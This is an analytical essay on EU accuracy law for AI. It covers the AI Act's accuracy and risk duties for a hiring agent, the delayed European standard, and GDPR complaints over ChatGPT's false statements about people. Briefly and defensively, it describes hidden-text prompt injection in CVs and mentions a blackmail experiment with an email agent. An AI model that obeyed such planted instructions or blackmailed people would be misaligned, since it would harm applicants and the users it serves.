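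The drawback is that the agent would no longer be general. The maker would have to stop advertising it for "any office task", because that would contradict the list. Customers buy such an agent partly for requests that nobody foresaw, and it could not take these on until the maker had tested them. The maker would also have to repeat the tests when it changed the model. The list also creates a perverse incentive, because a maker that restricts its agent anyway can leave the high-risk uses off the list and so perhaps escape Article 15.

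Even a complete list of tasks has technical limits. If a job combines five listed tasks, the agent gets each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole job right only 77% of the time. The list also wouldn't stop the agent from deleting a folder while it draws up a shortlist. To prevent that, the maker needs to limit the agent's actions, for example by restricting which folders it may change.

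A milder version seems more realistic. The maker would declare detailed metrics for recruitment and the other high-risk uses, and test everything else more loosely. The Commission's request for a standard gives this some support because, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, it ties the assessment of accuracy to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But Article 15 applies to the whole system, not just its risky uses, so authorities would have to accept that the "appropriate" accuracy for a low-risk task such as drawing up a seating plan is quite low, which doesn't seem unreasonable.

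### Risk management under Article 9

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's lifecycle. Gardhouse and colleagues call it a "partial corrective" to Article 15 because it does not depend on performance metrics. A provider can ask what would happen if the agent invented a criminal conviction, and take steps to prevent it, without first defining a perfect summary. The duty also continues after sale, which suits agents because their failures often emerge only in use. Their example is pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which colluded to raise margins.

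Article 9 would not fill every gap, because it covers only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The onion contract put only money at risk. Deleting a folder usually doesn't create a risk Article 9 covers either, unless the folder held the only copies of people's job applications.

Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the article arguably fails to deal adequately with harms that providers did not foresee and that emerge in real use.

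That conclusion is slightly too pessimistic. Schnurr notes that the risks a provider must consider include those found through monitoring after sale. Once Anthropic had published the blackmail experiment, for example, other makers of email agents could hardly call such behaviour unforeseeable, and they could reduce the risk by restricting what their agents may read and send. Article 9 can therefore address unexpected behaviour once it has been discovered, but it does little to protect the first person harmed.

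Monitoring depends heavily on the customer (the deployer), who sees failures first. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that although deployers choose an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings, their only performance-related duties are to monitor the system and keep logs. In the example, the firm gave the agent access to its files. Schnurr recommends that providers set up channels for deployers to report problems before they become serious incidents, and add what they learn to the instructions for use.

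### Ranking the 400 applicants

Recruitment is about the most favourable case for applying Article 15 to an office agent, since the task is known and precision and recall are available as metrics. Even so, the checklist by Punzi and colleagues has 488 questions covering Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV. They include what accuracy threshold the provider chose and why, whether recruiters can understand the declared metrics, and how the instructions deal with candidates whose scores are nearly identical. Punzi and colleagues leave quantitative evaluation to future work, and their checklist does not settle whether a recall of 70% is appropriate.

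Even if the maker declares that figure, Annex IV also requires the expected accuracy for particular groups. Suppose 30 of the 40 suitable applicants wrote their CVs in their first language and ten in their second. If the agent found 24 of the 30 and four of the ten, its recall was 80% for the first group and 40% for the second, although its overall recall was still 70%. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but a gap that size should prompt a larger test. If the gap persisted, an authority would find it much easier to object to the 40% than to the 70%.

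The invented conviction would not show up in any of these figures. The maker could declare a separate error rate for summaries, and an authority might accept one false statement in 400 as appropriate. Article 9 is stricter. An applicant could be denied the job because of a false criminal record, and the maker can reduce that risk by having the agent link every statement about a person to a passage in the CV or another source. A maker that took no such measure would have trouble showing that it had managed the risk, even if its average error rate was low.

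The deleted folder fits best under paragraph 4, as an error within the system. The maker could have the agent ask for confirmation before deleting anything, and keep a backup from which the firm can restore the folder.

Punzi and colleagues ask whether providers have protected their tools against "white-fonting", an attack under paragraph 5 in which an applicant hides text from human readers by making it the same colour as the page. An applicant may submit a CV but has no authority to tell the agent how to rank it. The provider can test for this by adding hidden instructions to some of the test CVs and measuring how far those applicants rise in the ranking. It can test web pages the same way. The required protection depends on the risks, so an agent that reads strangers' documents and can also delete files needs more protection than one that only produces a ranking.

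A maker that builds its agent on another company's model may struggle to answer many of these questions. Punzi and colleagues explain that the Act entitles the maker only to fairly general documentation about the model, while the fuller technical file goes to the AI Office and national authorities. The maker is still responsible for the agent's compliance. Under the Act, the two companies are expected to agree in writing on sharing the missing information, but the model's developer usually has much more bargaining power.

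## The draft European standard on accuracy and robustness

Article 15 leaves the maker of the office agent to work out what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. EU product law usually fills such gaps with a harmonised standard, a technical document that companies can follow to show they comply. European standards bodies are writing one for accuracy and robustness, but it is well behind schedule.

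### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, which the European Commission formally requests. For AI, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission made its first request in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and amended it in 2025.

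Experts in JTC 21 write the draft, while Commission officials observe and advise on the law. The draft then goes to public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through a national standards body, and the members of CEN and CENELEC hold a formal vote. The Commission assesses the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat it as complying with the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies may also prove compliance in other ways.

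An annex to each standard determines how far the presumption extends. CEN and CENELEC's *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a training presentation for committee officers, explains that this annex matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements they cover. A standard need not cover every relevant requirement, but its annex must accurately show which ones it does cover.

Suppose a clause required makers of recruitment tools to measure recall on at least 400 suitable applicants and publish the result with a confidence interval. The annex could link that clause to the duty to declare accuracy levels. An authority could then check compliance by reading the instructions for use and repeating the test. But the clause would not establish that the recall was high enough, so following it should not create a presumption that the level was "appropriate".

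### What the Commission requested

The request ties accuracy to the task a system was designed for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that it also warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy". The warning is useful because the agent that shortlists nobody would meet a standard that simply required 90% of outputs to be correct.

According to Tamponi and colleagues, the request also calls for concrete, verifiable specifications, including testing procedures. Because a standard can't address every intended purpose, the request calls for it to offer at least a range of technical options for the purposes it leaves out, with guidance on how providers should apply them. This is probably the most helpful part of the request for the maker of an office agent, whose product has no single purpose.

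The Commission's research centre has asked for a small number of horizontal requirements, which apply to all kinds of AI in all sectors. It also wants them to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They seem to be right about robustness, since a requirement that covers both a tumour scanner and a CV filter can't specify much about which disturbances to test.

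### The draft and its delays

prEN 18229-2 was meant to do this job ("prEN" marks a European standard that is not yet final). It began as the second part of an "AI trustworthiness framework". StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, says the framework was to answer five items in the Commission's request: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

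CEN and CENELEC do not allow working drafts to circulate outside the bodies involved, but the scope of this one is public. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) describes it on its page *AI trustworthiness framework* as covering "high-level horizontal requirements", guidance, and a method for adapting the requirements to particular stakeholders, domains or applications. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues write that the standard is intended to explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics, and what to document. They expect it to leave the choice of an acceptable level to the provider. The published scope contains no threshold and does not mention general-purpose systems or agents.

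Comments on the draft closed in Serbia on 6 January 2026. Since then, JTC 21 appears to have split it up. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists Part 2 as a standard on transparency, and StandICT.eu lists accuracy separately as Part 4 (prEN 18229-4). iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 1 as a standard on logging alone. If the parts follow the order of the request, human oversight is Part 3 and robustness will be Part 5, but this is a guess from the numbering. The German standards institute's page for Part 2, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has the old title "Accuracy and robustness" but describes a standard on transparency.

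The split has probably caused delay. CEN and CENELEC were originally due to deliver the AI standards by 30 April 2025, and Tamponi and colleagues later reported an expected date of early 2026. DIN lists 4 August 2026 as the start of its project on Part 4, with no draft or publication date. It lists 15 May 2025 as the start for the old combined part, and comments on that part closed in Serbia a little under eight months later. At the same pace, comments on Part 4 would close around the end of March 2027, leaving about eight months for revisions, a vote, the Commission's assessment and publication before the accuracy duty applies on 2 December 2027. The work could go faster because the drafters can reuse existing text, but there is little time to spare.

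The summary of Part 4 has also changed. It describes "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" that are not specific to any sector, but no longer mentions a method for adapting them to particular applications. The standard may well still include the method, since these summaries are only a few lines long. If it doesn't, providers will have less help deciding what accuracy means for a given task.

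### Standards for particular contexts

Tamponi and colleagues want much more of this adaptation. They say that which disturbances matter for a system depends on its use case, data and model. They compare two systems that use the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. One finds kidney cancer in tissue slides, and researchers tested it mainly against six kinds of deliberate attack on the images. The other finds signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and other researchers trained it on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Each test suited its own system but would have revealed little about the other system's weaknesses.

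Their proposal keeps horizontal standards for shared principles and vocabulary and adds more detailed standards for each domain. The domain standards would list the disturbances to expect, their sources and ways to reduce their effects. The standards bodies would also maintain a public repository of tests, benchmarks and good practice, where providers could add new methods and experience between official updates.

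This looks hard to apply to an agent with no fixed context. The maker of a tumour scanner knows the use case, data and model before selling it. The maker of the office agent knows the model, but the customer chooses the task and supplies most of the data after the sale.

The law reduces this problem, because only uses on a closed list can make an office agent high-risk. If the agent is high-risk because customers may use it for recruitment, credit checks and staff appraisal, its maker could apply a detailed standard for each use. The recruitment standard might require tests with badly scanned CVs, translated CVs and CVs containing hidden text. These standards would cover a good part of what the maker needs to show, even though nobody could write a standard for "any office task".

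Domain standards would still miss failures that come from being an agent. Hidden instructions in a web page, a tool that stops responding halfway through a job, and unnecessary permission to delete files cause much the same problems whether the agent is ranking applicants or checking credit. It would make more sense to organise tests for these failures by what an agent can read and change than by the sector it works in. The proposal by Tamponi and colleagues doesn't include tests organised this way, but it could accommodate them.

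The number of tests is also a problem. With ten relevant disturbances, testing each one alone and every pair together takes 55 tests per task. Thirty tasks need 1,650 tests, which is manageable for software. But users give agents jobs that combine tasks, and thirty tasks form 435 pairs. Running the 55 tests on every pair would take almost 24,000 tests, and many jobs involve more than two tasks, so testers would have to sample and the standard would have to specify how.

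For agents, the repository may be the best part of the proposal, because people often discover an agent's failures only after it is in use, and a repository can change faster than a standard. But contributions from providers would only be informative, so following them would give no presumption of conformity. Providers also have little commercial reason to publish embarrassing failures they find in their own agents.

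International standards don't yet fill the gap. Tamponi and colleagues had hoped that a planned third part of an international series on robustness would be more specific. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers statistical methods for testing neural networks. An agent also includes tools, permissions and instructions, which can fail even when its neural network works normally.

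### Documenting a choice or reaching a level

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard on accuracy to be mostly a process standard, which would set out how providers should choose and justify a level of performance. A performance standard would instead set the level they must reach.

There are good reasons for a process standard. Scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates across fields as different as medicine and recruitment, and a limit that suits today's models could soon be out of date. European standards bodies also tend to avoid hard value judgements. How many suitable applicants an agent may wrongly reject is partly a question of fairness, and it's not obvious that a committee of technical experts should answer it.

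A provider can follow a process perfectly and still sell a bad agent. Suppose a hiring agent finds only 40% of suitable applicants. Its provider can choose recall as the metric, measure it carefully, and justify the low result by writing that busy employers care more about short lists. This would satisfy a standard that required only a documented reason. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn of superficial compliance if nobody examines such choices closely.

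The European Commission's review criteria also weigh against a pure process standard. The Commission describes a checklist under which a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and make compliance objectively verifiable. Its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A requirement to record why a metric was chosen doesn't fit these criteria very well. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

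A performance standard would do better on that checklist but would work badly for an open-ended agent. A maker could reach a required overall score by testing more of the easy tasks, and a separate required level for each task would cover only the listed tasks.

A standard could also fix the rule for deriving the level and leave the number to the evidence. Schnurr's proposal to compare systems with the average human could be turned into such a rule. If recruiters find 65% of suitable applicants, the standard might require the whole 95% confidence interval for the agent's recall to lie above that figure. Here is how three agents would fare:

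| Rule | Finds 28 of 40 | Finds 280 of 400 | Finds 160 of 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document the metric and the reasons | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Recall of at least 70% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Interval entirely above the recruiters' 65% | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The maker of the first agent has to run a larger test only because of the comparison with recruiters. The agent with 280 out of 400 narrowly passes that comparison, since its interval starts at about 65.3%.

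This rule seems the most promising of the three for recruitment and other high-risk uses where people already do the same work. But it requires a fair measurement of human performance, and somebody still has to decide that matching the average recruiter is good enough. For tasks with no agreed right answer, a documented process may be the most that a standard can require. In that case the annex should not present the standard as covering the "appropriate level" in Article 15, because following the standard would show only that the provider had thought about what level is appropriate.

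### Who writes the standard

If a private committee writes rules with legal effect, it matters who is on the committee and whether outsiders can follow its work. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry involvement in setting standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025).

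The Commission disputes that industry dominates the committee, citing a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and outsiders can't easily check either because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer.

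In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It relied on two Court of Justice judgments. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

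The European Commission (2025) had earlier told the group that it was "not responsible for the content" that the standards bodies produce. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted that it must monitor their work in detail and check the final drafts. But it argued that a draft is not part of EU law before publication in the Official Journal, and that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies commercially. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee, because they would exclude AI companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

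The argument about expertise is a fair reason to let companies take part, but they can take part and still be named. The legal argument is also weaker than it looks, because the committee chooses the metrics and decides whether to set a threshold before a standard becomes part of EU law. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out that the Court has not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to minutes and lists of participants.

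The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions. Her press release two days later was titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

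How much this matters depends on what the standard contains. Few people outside the field will mind if a closed committee decides how to calculate a confidence interval, but they have more reason to object if it decides how often an agent may wrongly reject them for a job. A process standard avoids that objection by letting the provider decide, but the provider is also a private body and has more to gain from a lenient limit.

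### If no standard arrives in time

The accuracy duty applies from December 2027 whether or not the Official Journal lists a standard by then. Without one, the maker of the office agent must show compliance with Article 15 directly, without a presumption of conformity. It can still assess its recruitment agent itself. The main effect is uncertainty, because the maker and the authority may disagree about which metrics and levels are appropriate and have no agreed text to refer to.

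An existing international standard may not be an adequate substitute for the European one. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within organisations, for meeting the AI Act's quality management rules, and rejected it because its aim and concept of risk were too different from the Act's.

The Commission can also write "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act, which carry a presumption of conformity, as harmonised standards do. In February 2026 it was not planning any and was more inclined to fill gaps with guidance, though it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered an inadequate standard. Some national authorities have already published guidance. The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a non-binding guide to accuracy for providers to use while they wait for the standards, and a companion guide on robustness. Following these guides should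 help a provider explain its choices, but does not give it a presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC can submit standards only while the Commission's request is in force. If the delay lasts beyond the request's expiry, the Commission has to issue a new one, which "is not a quick exercise", according to a CEN and CENELEC training presentation.

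## Accurate personal data: the ChatGPT complaints under the GDPR

The applicant with the invented criminal conviction can rely on the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, without waiting for a European standard or for the AI Act's accuracy duty to apply in December 2027. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and requires the controller to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have a controller correct inaccurate data about them and complete incomplete data. Both articles apply regardless of whether an AI system is high-risk or how often it is right about other people.

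Most of the dispute about chatbots concerns a qualification in Article 5(1)(d), under which controllers must judge inaccuracy with regard to the purposes for which they process the data. The same entry can be accurate for one purpose and inaccurate for another. This test is much harder to apply to a chatbot that answers questions, writes poems and drafts contracts than to a payroll record, which exists so that an employer pays somebody the right amount.

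### Exam answers and a refugee register

The leading judgment on the role of purpose is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an open-book exam four times and then asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held on him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, which it did not regard as personal data.

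The CJEU disagreed and held that exam answers are personal data, because they show what a candidate knows, the institute collects them to assess the candidate, and the result can affect the candidate's career. The examiner's comments are personal data too, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts.

The CJEU ruled that this did not let candidates correct their wrong answers after the exam. The institute collected the answers to find out what Nowak knew at the time. His wrong answers were accurate data because they showed what he didn't know. The data would be inaccurate if the institute mixed up two scripts and credited one candidate with another's answers, or if the comments on file did not match what the examiner thought.

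In *Nowak*, the CJEU interpreted the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive with a very similar accuracy rule. It applied the same test under the GDPR itself in *Deldits* (2025), a case about Hungary's asylum register. VP, an Iranian national, obtained refugee status in 2014 based on medical certificates stating that VP was born female and had a male gender identity. The asylum authority still registered VP as female, and later refused to correct the entry because VP had not provided proof of gender reassignment surgery.

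According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), the Hungarian court must check the entry against the purpose of the register. If that purpose was to identify VP, the entry "would appear" to refer to VP's lived gender, not the gender assigned at birth. Hungary could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence that the entry was wrong, but it could not require proof of surgery. It also could not limit the right to correction because Hungarian law had no procedure for recognising a change of gender.

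Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, has since distinguished *Deldits* in a dispute about a different register. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), the Kúria reasoned that this register only reflects the sex recorded at birth, so an entry that differs from a person's lived gender is not inaccurate. EU Law Analysis calls this a misconception, because the register exists to hold the data needed to identify people. The outcome depends almost entirely on how the court describes the register's purpose.

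A company could try something similar with a chatbot by describing its purpose so modestly that no answer could be inaccurate. The GDPR limits this somewhat, because controllers must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and can't choose a convenient purpose once somebody complains.

### A wrong date of birth

In April 2024, the Vienna campaign group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. noyb did not name the complainant, but its founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him.

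Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (noyb, 2024) reports that OpenAI answered that it could not correct the data. It said it could block certain prompts, such as those containing Schrems's name, but only by blocking all information about him. *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (Christakis, 2024) reports that OpenAI also argued that, because Schrems is a public figure, a complete block would interfere with its freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed.

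noyb claimed a breach of the accuracy principle. It also claimed a breach of the right of access under Article 15, because OpenAI had not disclosed what data about Schrems it processed or where they came from. It wanted the authority to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy, order it to answer the access request and comply with the GDPR, and fine it.

noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that the Austrian authority tried conciliation in May 2024 and planned to send the complaint to Ireland if that failed, because OpenAI has its main EU establishment there. OpenAI replied to the access request in June, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. In January 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit. noyb still listed it as pending at the end of 2025.

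### The false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

noyb's second complaint concerns a far more harmful error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime. The answer did, however, include his real home town and the right number of sons, and it came close to the real age gap between them. A reader who knew Holmen slightly might have found it convincing.

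noyb complained to the Norwegian authority, Datatilsynet, in March 2025. In the complaint, noyb (2025) relies only on Article 5(1)(d), without invoking the right to rectification in Article 16. It asks the authority to do three things:

- order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model, which means training it further, so that it gives accurate results about Holmen
- restrict the processing of his data during the investigation
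- consider a fine.

OpenAI had answered Holmen's own complaint with what noyb describes as a template reply. OpenAI's terms warn users that output may not accurately reflect real people, and noyb treats this warning as an admission that the model cannot comply with the accuracy principle.

By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to search the web when users ask who somebody is. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges that this change stopped ChatGPT from repeating the murder story. noyb still wants an order, because it believes the false data may remain inside the model. The DPC has since become the lead authority for this complaint too. The last entry in noyb's case log dates from June 2025, and the complaint was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after noyb filed it.

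In its complaint, noyb argues that OpenAI broke the law because the output was false and OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to keep it accurate. But noyb doesn't identify a step that OpenAI should have taken before Holmen typed his question. This omission doesn't matter if Article 5(1)(d) makes controllers answerable for every false statement. If the duty is to take reasonable steps, the DPC will have to work out what those steps were.

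### Plausible text or facts about people

Neither complaint has produced a ruling on the purpose of ChatGPT's answers. The most favourable view for OpenAI is that the purpose is to generate plausible text. ChatGPT predicts which words are likely to come next, OpenAI tells users this, and such a system will sometimes produce invented stories. On this view, errors would be tolerable as long as users know about them.

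*Nowak* offers little support for this view. The CJEU accepted wrong exam answers as accurate data because they revealed something true about Nowak. The murder story reveals nothing true about Holmen, only something about how the model works. It is much closer to the mixed-up exam scripts, where a person's file contains information that doesn't belong to them.

In 2023, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where Europe's data protection authorities coordinate their work, set up a task force on ChatGPT. The task force reported its preliminary views in May 2024. According to *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, it accepted that the purpose of the processing is to train ChatGPT and not necessarily to provide accurate information, and it placed the burden of proving compliance on OpenAI.

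But the task force noted that users are likely to take ChatGPT's outputs, including those about individuals, as fact. It said that warnings help users avoid misunderstandings but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*. These views were a "common denominator" among national authorities whose investigations were still under way, according to The Express Tribune's *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*, and not a decision against OpenAI.

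The task force's position can be read as consistent if training and answering are separate processing with separate purposes. If the only purpose were to train a model, it would be hard to see why users' beliefs about its answers should matter. A company might train a model on a false newspaper story because the story is a useful example of Norwegian prose. But when a user asks who Holmen is, the purpose is to tell the user who Holmen is. What users believe about the answers is decent evidence of that purpose, and so is OpenAI's decision to add web search for this kind of question.

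Britain's ICO took a similar view in draft guidance of April 2024, which Christakis discusses: whether a generative model's outputs need to be accurate depends on the model's specific purpose. A model that helps game designers invent storylines may attach fictional events to real people, but a model that summarises customer complaints has to be accurate about the customers. This test works well for a product with one use, but a general chatbot can do both jobs, so the purpose has to come from the request.

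| What the system does with Holmen's name | Likely purpose | Is the murder story inaccurate? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learns from a text that contains the story | Learning patterns in language | Arguably not |
| Writes a crime novel about him on request | Fiction | Probably not, though other laws may apply |
| Answers the question "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" | Informing the user | Yes |
| Summarises his job application | Helping an employer choose | Yes |

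This reading also helps decide whether a hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data at all, a question that comes before accuracy. Jansen suggests in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. The story about Holmen seems clearly to be personal data. *Nowak* requires only that information be linked to a particular person by its content, purpose or effect, and the story included his full name, his home town and the number of his sons. Information doesn't have to be true to be personal data, because otherwise there would never be false personal data to correct.

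Where the purpose is to inform, a warning does not change it. Suppose a credit agency printed "may contain errors" on every report. It would still have to correct a false entry about an unpaid loan. noyb makes essentially this argument when it objects that a company can't escape its duty by adding a small disclaimer. Christakis is more sympathetic to the warnings and prefers to call them "explainers", because they teach users how the system works. Both can be right. A warning may make a user less likely to believe the story about Holmen, and so count as one reasonable step, without being the only step that the law requires. (Defamation and consumer law have their own rules on disclaimers.)

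### What counts as a reasonable step

noyb takes a strict line. One of its lawyers argued in 2024 that a system which can't produce accurate and transparent results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". The argument is consistent, but it would be drastic in practice. Every language model makes some mistakes about people, so a literal application would stop chatbots from discussing any living politician.

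Christakis warns against demanding absolute accuracy, and against fining a company for a harmless wrong guess by its chatbot about a celebrity's birthday. He prefers the CJEU's approach to search engines in *Google Spain* (2014), where the company acts after a person asks it to. The company must then do what it can within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities".

The comparison with search engines is of limited help to OpenAI. A search engine links to a page that somebody else wrote, and the person concerned can also pursue the author. The story about Holmen had no such author. A remedy on request also helps only people who discover the error, and Holmen discovered it because he happened to type in his own name.

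Still, reasonable steps exist between perfect accuracy and a warning. Christakis describes several that developers had introduced or could introduce by late 2024:

- detecting that a question names a private person, and declining to answer
- checking for an approved removal request before generating an answer about somebody
- retrieving outside sources and linking the answer to them
- letting users check individual statements against the web.

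He also expects that filters may one day remove a single false detail about a public figure without hiding everything else.

These measures weaken OpenAI's argument that it had to choose between giving a wrong birthday and saying nothing about Schrems. ChatGPT could have stated that it did not have the date, or looked it up. The DPC would need to investigate whether OpenAI could have made it do so reliably in early 2024. But "reasonable" depends on what is possible at the time, so the duty becomes stricter as the tools improve. Because web search stopped ChatGPT from repeating the Holmen story, a provider would now struggle to justify answering questions about private individuals without it.

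noyb could also draw on *Deldits*, where Hungary could not rely on its own lack of a procedure to deny a correction. A developer that builds a system with no way to correct errors is in a slightly similar position. The analogy only goes so far, because Hungary could create a procedure by passing a law, whereas nobody may yet know how to remove one false belief from a model without side effects. It does suggest that a developer should think about correction before release instead of treating its absence as a fact of nature.

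### Whether the model itself holds personal data

noyb wants OpenAI to change the model as well as its answers. That request may fail if the model contains no personal data. The data protection authority in Hamburg took this view in a discussion paper of July 2024, which Christakis sets out in detail, and the Danish authority had taken a similar one.

A language model consists largely of weights, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The Hamburg authority argues that training breaks text into fragments and turns them into mathematical relationships, which lose the link to specific individuals. When the model writes about somebody, it creates new text instead of looking up an entry. Researchers can sometimes extract personal data from a model, but the authority thinks the weights still don't count as personal data because extraction generally takes too much skill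 and effort.

If that is correct, storing a model is not processing under the GDPR, and nobody can demand that a developer correct the weights. People can still demand access, correction and erasure for the inputs and outputs of a chatbot built on the model. Those outputs include false answers about public figures, so a critic quoted by Christakis misread the paper in worrying that developers would no longer be responsible for them.

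Other critics have a better argument, which Christakis sums up as "If it comes out, it must be in there". A model that reliably produces Donald Trump's date of birth seems to hold the date in some form, even if nobody can locate it in the model. The French authority and the joint conference of German authorities favour a case-by-case assessment, which seems sensible because a model may have effectively memorised a president's birthday while containing nothing specific about most private individuals.

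The dispute matters less for hallucinations, because nobody has to show that the murder story was stored anywhere. The false statement existed at the latest when ChatGPT displayed it. The harder problem is that deleting one false answer does not prevent the next. Suppose a model gives a false answer about a person one time in 50, and 200 people ask about that person. About four of them will see a false answer, and the chance that at least one does is 98%. Deleting the answer from one conversation does not change those odds for the next 200 people.

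An Article 16 request therefore fits a chatbot rather awkwardly, because it concerns data that already exist. Article 5(1)(d) fits better, since reasonable steps can include a filter or a web search that makes future errors less likely. That may have been a good reason for noyb to rely on it alone in the Holmen case. An order to fine-tune the model is harder to justify if a less burdensome change to the chatbot achieves the same thing. noyb responds that the GDPR covers internal data as much as shared data, but that helps only if the model actually contains the false story.

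Correcting the training data is also difficult. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a Dutch complaint from someone who wanted a copy of all their personal data that OpenAI had used to train its models. OpenAI explained that its training data are not indexed by individual. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and did not find the complainant's, but such a search can't find every mention of a person. OpenAI promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training. The DPC asked whether the complainant was satisfied, received no reply, and treated the case as settled, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI's response was enough.

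### The annulled Italian fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had already fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, Rome's ordinary court, annulled the decision. The court did not rule on accuracy, so the annulment was not a victory for OpenAI on hallucinations.

The court lists five violations behind the fine: failing to report a data breach to the Garante, failing to show a legal basis for training, having an inadequate privacy policy, lacking age checks, and failing to run an earlier information campaign. The list does not include a breach of the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), although the Garante had raised ChatGPT's inaccuracy when it temporarily restricted the service in March 2023.

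The court also did not rule on the merits of those five findings. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that processes data across European borders is supervised mainly by the authority in the country where it has its main or only European establishment. The DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened its case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by then.

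Judge Damiana Colla rejected this distinction. Relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion, she held that if the lead authority changes at any time before a final decision, the pending case must move to the new one. The Garante had started its case lawfully but should have handed it over. Because the judge accepted OpenAI's first ground, she did not need to examine the other nine.

The judgment still matters to noyb, which had directed the Holmen complaint at OpenAI's American company to keep it in Norway, arguing that the Dublin office was a formality staffed mostly by sales and customer support employees. The Rome court treated that office as OpenAI's sole European establishment. Its ruling does not bind authorities elsewhere, but the complaint has gone to Ireland anyway. The Garante had also sent the DPC its files on violations it considered ongoing. The judgment does not list those violations, but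 a chatbot that keeps producing false statements about people would fit the description.

The first decision on accuracy is therefore likely to come from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which has given few hints about it. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC's report on five years of supervising AI, includes a chapter of observations on AI technologies. The chapter has headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for accuracy. This is only weak evidence of the DPC's priorities, because supervising companies and deciding complaints are separate work.

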